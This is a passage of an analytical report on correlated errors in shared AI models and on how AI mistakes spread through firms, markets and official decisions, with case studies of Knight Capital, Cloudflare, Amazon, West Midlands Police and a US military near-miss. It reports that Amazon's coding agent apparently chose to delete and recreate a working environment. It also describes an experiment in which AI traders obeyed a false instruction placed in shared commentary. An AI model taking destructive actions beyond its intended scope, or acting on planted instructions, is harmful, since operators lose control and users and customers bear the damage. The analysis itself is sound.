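In one example, two firms choose from three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Under a standard formula for noisy rankings (the Mallows model), each firm's recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth an average of 4.47 in total, compared with 4.48 if both use their own recruiters.

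The difference comes from the firm that hires second. If it uses the shared ranking, it gets the second candidate on a list that may be wrong even about the first, whereas its own recruiters would give it their first choice, who may be someone the other firm overlooked.

The loss in this example is about a quarter of one per cent, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much better than the recruiters. The theorem shows that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and has this effect, but it doesn't show that real algorithms usually do.

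### How often different models make the same mistake

A firm might hope to avoid shared mistakes by buying its checker from a different company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models from different companies differ. (This is not the group that compared teams of agents.) They examined cases where two models were both wrong in two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

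| Collection | Models | Questions | Both chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, and again found that the models' errors were strongly correlated. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

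Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others. It marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may give the same one. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as sharing an error. The percentages also don't show how often two models are wrong together, which a firm would need to know to use the formula for two checkers.

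More recent research suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, a vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would have been right on about 98%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

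For forecasts, researchers can express the same problem as an effective number of forecasters:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated prediction market of ten agents got 67.6% of its questions right, no better than one agent working alone, which got 70.2%.

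Using several companies' models may not reduce shared errors much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster, including human experts, is wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) still warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

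Nobody has established why the errors converge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar use of human feedback in training.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

A job applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the other firms' software makes the same mistake. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced a way to study how such correlated errors affect individuals. Kim and colleagues applied it to language models by calculating the share of applicants whom no firm would interview.

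In the study's hiring scenario, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interview. When the firms used models picked at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so 20% isn't a rate of unfair rejection.

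The results differed when Kim and colleagues simulated a whole job market, in which each firm had one vacancy and kept making offers until someone accepted. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

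In simulations with 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, even though those models made more correlated errors than a random selection did, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The simulations didn't use records of actual applicants, so they don't show how often hiring software shuts anyone out.

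### Experiments with AI traders

Correlated behaviour is a risk in financial markets because a price can crash if everyone sells at once. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how the market had moved. Traders herd if they ignore their hint and follow the market.

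Four language models herded less than the professionals. The models acted on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded that information because of other traders' actions in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the market.

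Trivial details could still mislead the models. They made very few rational decisions when red meant that the asset was probably valuable and green meant that it probably wasn't. A thousand traders using these models could all make that mistake at the same time without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say their study doesn't cover this kind of correlation.

Prices have also been fairly stable in other laboratory markets with AI traders. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices usually stayed near the asset's underlying value, though the agents' final results varied less than people's. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different models behave very differently, and suggests that earlier markets may have looked stable because they included too few kinds of agent.

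Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested both the benefit and the danger of similar traders. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly the models behaved after accounting for the gap between price and true value. More capable models behaved more alike, but models from the same company weren't significantly more alike than others. Averaging any number of them would still leave about half of a single model's variance. Because the study tested only seven models, this is weak evidence about models in general.

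They then built a market in which the true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced more of the traders who acted at random. The effect reversed when every AI trader received the same commentary, which contained a false claim that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. Under that condition, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large with only AI traders as with only random traders.

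Each of these markets used one model at a time, and the commentary included an instruction that traders using quite different models might also have obeyed. The result is therefore better evidence for the danger of a shared false input than for the danger of similar models. The closest office equivalent would be many firms whose tools all draw on the same inaccurate database.

### What financial authorities have observed and what they fear

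Authorities have documented dependence on suppliers, but not a market crisis caused by similar AI models. The Financial Stability Board said in October 2025 that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. However, only a few of the 28 respondents to its member survey reported collecting data on such correlations.

In 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thought that firms had not yet deployed agentic AI in a way that would present a systemic risk, judging by The Star and the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

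The more alarming statements are scenarios or judgements about risk, not records of losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) considers a scenario in which a weakness in a widely used model leads many firms to misjudge the same risks. According to Financial Institutions News, they might misprice credit, and AI-informed traders might take increasingly similar positions. In February 2025 Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). The International Monetary Fund's 2024 survey of people in capital markets identified dependence on a few vendors as a key vulnerability, according to the Financial Stability Board.

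By July 2026 the Bank of England was paying more attention to a different danger. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reports that the Bank stressed the growing ability of AI models to find and exploit software flaws. Shared software makes such attacks worse, but they come from an attacker rather than from a mistaken output.

The most pessimistic analysis is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper that doesn't represent the Federal Reserve's views. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that if many agents share a model, adding more agents can't reduce the common part of the risk. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove that risk. Because the parameters are illustrative, the paper doesn't show how large the shared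 risk is in any actual market. Its claim that monitoring can't help against irreversible harm also assumes that review can't stop the harmful action.

### The case for sharing a model

Limiting shared dependence also has drawbacks. A large supplier can usually do more testing than a small one, and the Financial Stability Board notes that outside providers can make financial firms more resilient. If 100 manufacturers each used a different tool just to avoid sharing one, many would have to use a worse tool.

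A shared tool can also shorten the detection delay. Suppose each of 100 manufacturers has a 1% chance per day of noticing that its tool misreads a certain date format. A manufacturer with its own tool has to find the fault itself, which takes 100 days on average. If all 100 share the tool, someone notices after about a day and a half on average, and the supplier can correct the fault for everyone.

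This advantage depends on the first customer reporting the fault and the supplier acting on it. It also depends on customers noticing faults independently. If they all check the tool's output with the same second model, they may all miss the error.

For similar reasons, some theorists think the dangers of monoculture are overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine several algorithms. In its hiring simulations, a shared combination did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market the paper models.

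These results weaken the case for forcing every firm to use a different model. But combining algorithms works best when their errors are independent, and 15 language models voting on questions of Colombian law did worse than the best single model. Overall welfare can also be high even when every firm rejects the same few applicants. When a supplier corrects a shared model, each customer still has to find the wrong figures it has stored.

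## Investigated cases: failures within minutes or hours

The public records of a few failures are detailed enough to trace an error from its origin to its repair. One is the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, which stopped many unrelated websites at once. Another is the 2012 failure at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, where conventional software sent millions of unwanted orders. That failure involved no AI, so it shows what speed and tight coupling can do by themselves. The third is a group of outages at Amazon between December 2025 and March 2026, in which the role of AI tools is disputed.

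### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

A Knight program called SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS, which meant that Power Peg would never stop once it started. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nothing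 switched Power Peg on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The flag would now start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Installing code in stages often reveals such mistakes, but the programme hadn't begun, so presumably no flagged orders had arrived to expose this one.

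The first sign came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the opening. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly trace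 them.

They looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC doesn't explain why, but the new code was the latest change, and undoing that is usually a sensible first step. Here it made things worse, because flagged orders now started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order and 1,500 per second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted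 for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller failure, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight changed the desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only an exact repeat.

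### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that delivers pages and blocks attacks. One of its products detects bots, which are automated visitors, by using a machine-learning model to score every request. Customers can block the requests that look automated. The model gets its list of inputs, called features, from a file. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, a program rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

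Cloudflare (2025) published its own account of the outage, with this timeline (in UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the access permissions of a database |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers investigate Workers KV, a storage service that showed the first symptoms |
| 13:05 | They route Workers KV and a login service around the failing software, and errors decrease |
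| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | They send out a correct file, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

By this timeline, the main failure lasted about three hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a later plan to prevent such outages, gives about two hours and ten minutes. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, measured the outage from outside and put its start at about 11:30.

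The program that built the file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying where to look. This had worked because only one set of tables was visible to the program. The permission change, which was meant to improve security and reliability, made the underlying tables visible as well, so features appeared in the file more than once.

The software on Cloudflare's machines allowed for 200 features, well above the usual 60 or so, and crashed when the new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, which would make only about 120 features, so the duplication was presumably greater.) Unlike the purchasing system's check on delivery times, which would let a wrong 12 through, this limit caught the bad data. The harm occurred because the software then stopped handling traffic instead of continuing with the previous file.

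Some customers were on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore also blocked real people, and no error page showed that the scores were wrong. This failure is more like the wrong delivery time in the purchasing workflow than the crash is. Cloudflare doesn't say how many visitors it affected.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, with good reason. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, and the new file sent out every five minutes was faulty only when the program had run on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its network, coincidentally went down at the same time, so it looked as if someone was attacking both. There had also been a series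 of large attacks shortly before.

Cloudflare's debugging systems also slowed the network. They automatically added information to each error, and there were so many errors that this used a lot of computing power. Most customers couldn't log in to their control panels because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. After the repair, so many people tried to log in that the control panel became less available again from 14:40 to 15:30.

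### Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Amazon hasn't published a comparable timeline for any of its outages. The evidence consists of Financial Times articles, based on unnamed employees and internal documents, and two short statements in which Amazon disputes those articles. Other outlets have summarised the Financial Times reporting.

In mid-December, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The outage lasted 13 hours. According to the Financial Express article *Amazon's AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes by itself. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that employees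 also described an earlier outage involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer.

The longest of several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 began early in the afternoon of 5 March and lasted about six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. The next day, *Amazon website, app glitch impacts online customers* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reported that Amazon had attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

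Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the note linked the incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and other factors. One factor was the use of generative AI tools without fully established safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*.

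The table compares the two accounts.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in December? | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | An engineer had misconfigured access rights |
| Why was it possible? | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | The same could happen with any tool or by hand |
| How large was it? | A 13-hour disruption | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
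| Was there a second AWS outage? | Employees described two outages involving AI tools | No |
| How did AI contribute in March? | The note linked AI-assisted changes to a trend of incidents | AI tools were involved in one incident, and AI-written code in none |

The two accounts of the December disruption can both be true. In its February statement, Amazon called the disruption user error. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Those permissions determined what the agent could delete, and the agent chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same, but might have hesitated before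 deleting a working system.

The dispute about a second outage is partly about where it happened. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company had accepted that there were two incidents when it told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error".

The accounts for March cover different periods. The briefing note described incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers outages within about a week, so one AI-related incident in that week is consistent with a longer trend. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or remove a claim it had found to be wrong, and either may be the case.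 The company says the newspaper has since corrected some of its claims.

### Where the inaccurate advice came from

In its March statement, Amazon traced the one AI-related incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that Amazon's systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. These claims seem contradictory but may be compatible, since the advice explains the engineer's mistake and the weak safeguards explain why it did so much damage.

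Amazon's description outlines the error's path. Someone wrote a wiki page that was presumably correct at the time, but nobody updated it when the systems or procedures it described changed. An AI tool used the page to answer an engineer, the engineer acted on the answer, and the mistake spread further through the retail systems than it should have.

The word "inferred" suggests that the page didn't contain the advice in that form. An engineer who read the page might have noticed an old date or the name of a system that Amazon no longer used. The tool's answer may have left out such clues, which would have made it harder to recognise that the information was outdated.

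Amazon hasn't said what the advice was, whether the tool showed its source, how long the page had been out of date, whether other engineers received the same advice or which of the March outages this was. NDTV reported that one of the outages was related to Q, which may be the same incident. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Correcting only the tool's answer would have left the old page for the next person or tool to use.

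### Coupling, speed, feedback and reversibility

All three firms had tight coupling where the error entered. Nothing between SMARS and the exchanges could stop an unwanted order, and every Cloudflare machine loaded the new file without testing it first. In December, the Amazon engineers could make the change without a second person. Coupling was looser at some later points. Cloudflare could route two services around the failing software, which reduced the damage before anyone had found the cause. The December disruption at Amazon stayed within one service and one region.

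The errors spread at very different speeds. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, while Cloudflare distributed a file every five minutes. The bad advice at Amazon travelled only as fast as an engineer could read and act on it. That slow step evidently didn't contain the error, because the engineer had to be misled only once before Amazon's systems spread it. Maas expected slow human organisations to contain AI errors, but they can do so only if people have another chance to catch an error after the first person accepts it.

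Knight and Cloudflare got feedback quickly but found it hard to interpret. Cloudflare's automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, so faster detection could have saved no more than that. Engineers then needed almost three hours to stop the bad files. In the exposure formula, time to stop made up nearly all of Cloudflare's total, whereas detection delay made up most of the total in the purchasing example.

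Knight could have stopped the faulty orders before finding their cause, by disconnecting SMARS from the market. If its losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but the SEC found that its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting would have been harder for Cloudflare, because its customers pay it to keep their traffic flowing.

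How easily each failure could be reversed explains much of the difference in damage. Cloudflare restored most services six minutes after it stopped the bad files, though its customers couldn't recover the visits they had missed. Knight couldn't simply delete its trades, because they involved other investors, and it lost money on the unwanted positions. Deleting an environment at Amazon may take one command, but if the Financial Times is right, the deletion was followed by 13 hours of disruption.

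Knight and Cloudflare both tried to go back to an earlier version, but only Cloudflare succeeded. Its engineers confirmed that the old file worked before sending it to the whole network. Knight's earlier version contained the fault, which its staff discovered by running it on the live market.

Each error started with something that had once worked. Power Peg worked correctly until Knight moved the counter, Cloudflare's database request was fine until 11:05 that morning, and the wiki page was presumably accurate when someone wrote it. All three would have passed a check when they were first written. To catch the problem, someone would have had to check, after a later change, what still depended on the old arrangement.

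### The part AI played

AI played no part at Knight. At Cloudflare, the fault came from a permission change and a database request that was too general, not from the machine-learning model. But the file existed to supply the model, and it was sent everywhere so quickly because the model needed fresh inputs. The fault therefore spread through the AI product, though any other file sent to every machine every five minutes could have spread a fault the same way. For customers on the older software, the detector also passed the fault on by producing wrong scores.

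No public document establishes what role AI played in Amazon's December disruption. If the Financial Times account is accurate, the agent's choice was the immediate cause, though the permissions made it possible. If the agent deleted nothing and the problem was only a misconfigured role, the use of AI was incidental.

The wiki incident is clearer, because Amazon says that an AI tool gave the advice. The tool passed an existing error to a person who acted on it, and may have added to the error by making its own inference from the page. This is the closest of these cases to the purchasing workflow. For the other March outages, the only public evidence of AI involvement is the disputed briefing note. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the March outages as a reminder that even the largest organisations can run into problems when they deploy AI. Only one of the outages clearly supports that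 point, though it may be true.

### What a single case can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that errors can spread along a particular path. The March 2026 incident, for example, showed that professional engineers do not always recognise outdated advice from an AI tool before acting on it. Cases also reveal mechanisms that experiments would probably miss, such as a staged update that makes a fault come and go.

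We can't tell from these cases how often errors spread this way. Cloudflare's program produces a file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and almost all of them do no harm. Cloudflare's account describes one bad series in detail, but doesn't report how many other faulty files caused no trouble or were caught in time. We would need those numbers too to estimate the risk. Perrow's complaint about accident investigators also applies to Knight's 97 unread e-mails. They would be a less obvious warning if staff had been right to ignore similar e-mails on other days.

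It is unclear how many changes at Amazon involve AI, but Jacobs reports that the company had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least weekly. If use is that common, AI will be involved in many incidents even if it causes none of them. For example, if AI tools played a part in half of all changes and had no effect on their safety, the chance that at least one of four unrelated incidents involved an AI tool would be 94%. Amazon could therefore be right that AI's involvement was a coincidence, but its employees could also be right that the December outage was foreseeable.

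Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support this claim, it could publish how many changes its engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each led to incidents. It would also have to compare similar changes, because engineers may use AI mostly for routine work, which would make the tools look safer than they are.

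## Investigated cases: AI text in reports and decisions

At Knight, Cloudflare and Amazon, people could see within minutes or hours that something had gone wrong, even if they couldn't tell what. A false sentence in a report doesn't take a website offline, so it can stay there for weeks while people copy it into other documents.

Copying a chatbot's answer also gives each new reader more reason to believe it and less chance of finding out where it came from, even though the evidence for it is no better. If someone pastes the answer into a memo, the next reader sees only a colleague's memo. A senior official who repeats it in a letter adds their own authority.

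A claim can lose its source the first time someone copies it carelessly. If people include the source four times out of five when they copy a claim, only about a third of claims still have one after five successive copies. People rarely restore a missing source, because they would have to trace it again.

### A football match that never took place

Supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, were barred from its match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, convened by the city council, had recommended giving them no tickets, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the Home Secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, to examine the evidence behind it.

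Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports a separate inquiry by members of Parliament (MPs), who questioned the police twice and also saw confidential evidence. Together they give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | West Midlands officers ask Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
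| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally |
| 10 October | A police commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After a second oral briefing, the group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets |
| 24 October | The group considers the question again, with a written police report that includes the invented match |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match didn't come from an AI search |
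| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force doesn't use AI |
| 12 January | He corrects this in a letter |

According to the report of 24 October, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Someone at the force told Cooke's inspectors that the false claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination.

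Anyone could have caught this by checking a list of past fixtures. The force also had an intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some of the report's material never passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The police may have skipped these steps because they had at most eight days to write the report, during a public row, but Cooke doesn't say so.

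People outside the force didn't catch the errors either. The advisory group's chair had asked for "robust" information, but the committee criticised the group for failing to challenge what it received, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The elected commissioner who oversees the force had an official Dutch report that contradicted the police account. On 1 December he quoted it at length to MPs, and in the same session told them he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

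### Claims that grew as officers repeated them

Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the 24 October report, all about Amsterdam.

| Police claim | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder | Dutch police said 1,200 |
| Over 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential areas |
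| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

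The reported number of officers grew in stages. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. West Midlands Police's records of its briefing from the Dutch police give about 2,000, as does the letter of 10 October. Two weeks later the figure was 5,000, which the Dutch police say they had mentioned in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Nobody can check what the Dutch police said at the briefing, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took notes by hand threw them away after writing them up in an email.

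The claim about the river changed in a different way. In the words the committee quotes, the letter of 10 October mentioned only that "people were thrown into the river". The later report said that Maccabi fans had thrown them in. It kept the river but turned the victim into the culprit, much as the figure of 50,000 in the translation experiment stayed the same while its meaning changed.

Some cautious wording also disappeared. The report described the fans as "apparently intentionally targeting" Muslim communities. In a letter to the committee on 21 November, an assistant chief constable wrote that the fans had "deliberately targeted" those communities.

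The report also shaped what the public heard. An officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had drawn its main press messages from the report. In interviews, police representatives presented the fans' behaviour as the basis for the ban and left out wider concerns about protest and public safety. Cooke doesn't say that the invented match appeared in these messages. A press release of 16 October, a week before the report was written, had the same emphasis, so the report can't fully explain that emphasis.

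By December, similar claims about Amsterdam had appeared in documents by the operation's commanders, in the assistant chief constable's letter and in the chief constable's evidence to Parliament. These officers were relying on much of the same material, but an outsider could easily have taken the similarity for independent agreement among several informed people.

### Why the force denied using AI

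On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said the force had traced it to a Google search. Six days later he wrote that the source was Copilot, and that he had learned this while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection.

The committee concluded that Guildford hadn't intended to mislead it. According to evidence it saw, the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and staff didn't initially tell him about it. Others in the force knew by 6 January, but no one had told him before he gave evidence that day. The committee still criticised his lack of curiosity, because MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

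The denial seems to have spread in much the same way as the match. Guildford said he had relied on advice, and he told MPs on 6 January that he had a note on the subject. The chief constable had therefore given Parliament an unchecked account from inside the force.

### Whether AI caused the ban

The invented match can't explain the original ban, because the group gave its advice eight days before it received the report. The police also had reasons to worry, having received intelligence in early September of high local tension, including calls for people to "arm themselves".

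Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. He thought the force's expectations of Maccabi fans influenced the content of its assessments and how strongly it presented them. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous, which fits this explanation. Random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. The committee agreed with Cooke, and couldn't rule out that political pressure also played a part.

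However, the committee's evidence on AI goes further than Cooke's. It saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam, not just the match, came from a Copilot query, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also understood that some of the information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. That letter reached the chair before the first advice, so AI errors may have contributed to the original ban. The police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind.

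Confirmation bias could also have combined with the use of AI. A researcher who expects trouble may ask an AI tool for examples of it, and has little reason to check an answer that fits that expectation.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating five people. It saw indications of possible gross misconduct by three of them (Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member) and of possible misconduct by two other senior officers. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone has a case to answer.

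The IOPC's description of the case also became less accurate with repetition. In January, its director general cited the "briefings and intelligence report" that underpinned the ban, in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. In August, the IOPC wrote that the 24 October briefing had underpinned the ban, though at most that document helped to keep an existing ban in place.

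### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

In the spring of 2026, a single AI error was apparently the whole basis for a military operation, whereas the AI search in the police case supplied one of many claims for a ban that had other grounds. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the military case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

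Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

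That second use probably caused much of the harm. A chatbot's guess about a manifest might have prompted questions, but the AI put the guess into a standard format that, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Reformatting the guess added no evidence. Unless the analyst also asked the AI to check the cargo, it had nothing to compare the guess against, like a link in the translation chain.

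The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The time needed to prepare the boarding gave officials a chance to check the report. They might not have had that chance if the report had gone straight to a system that could fire a weapon. The delay helped only because officials used it to look again, and none of the accounts explains what made them do so.

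### What is unconfirmed about the ship

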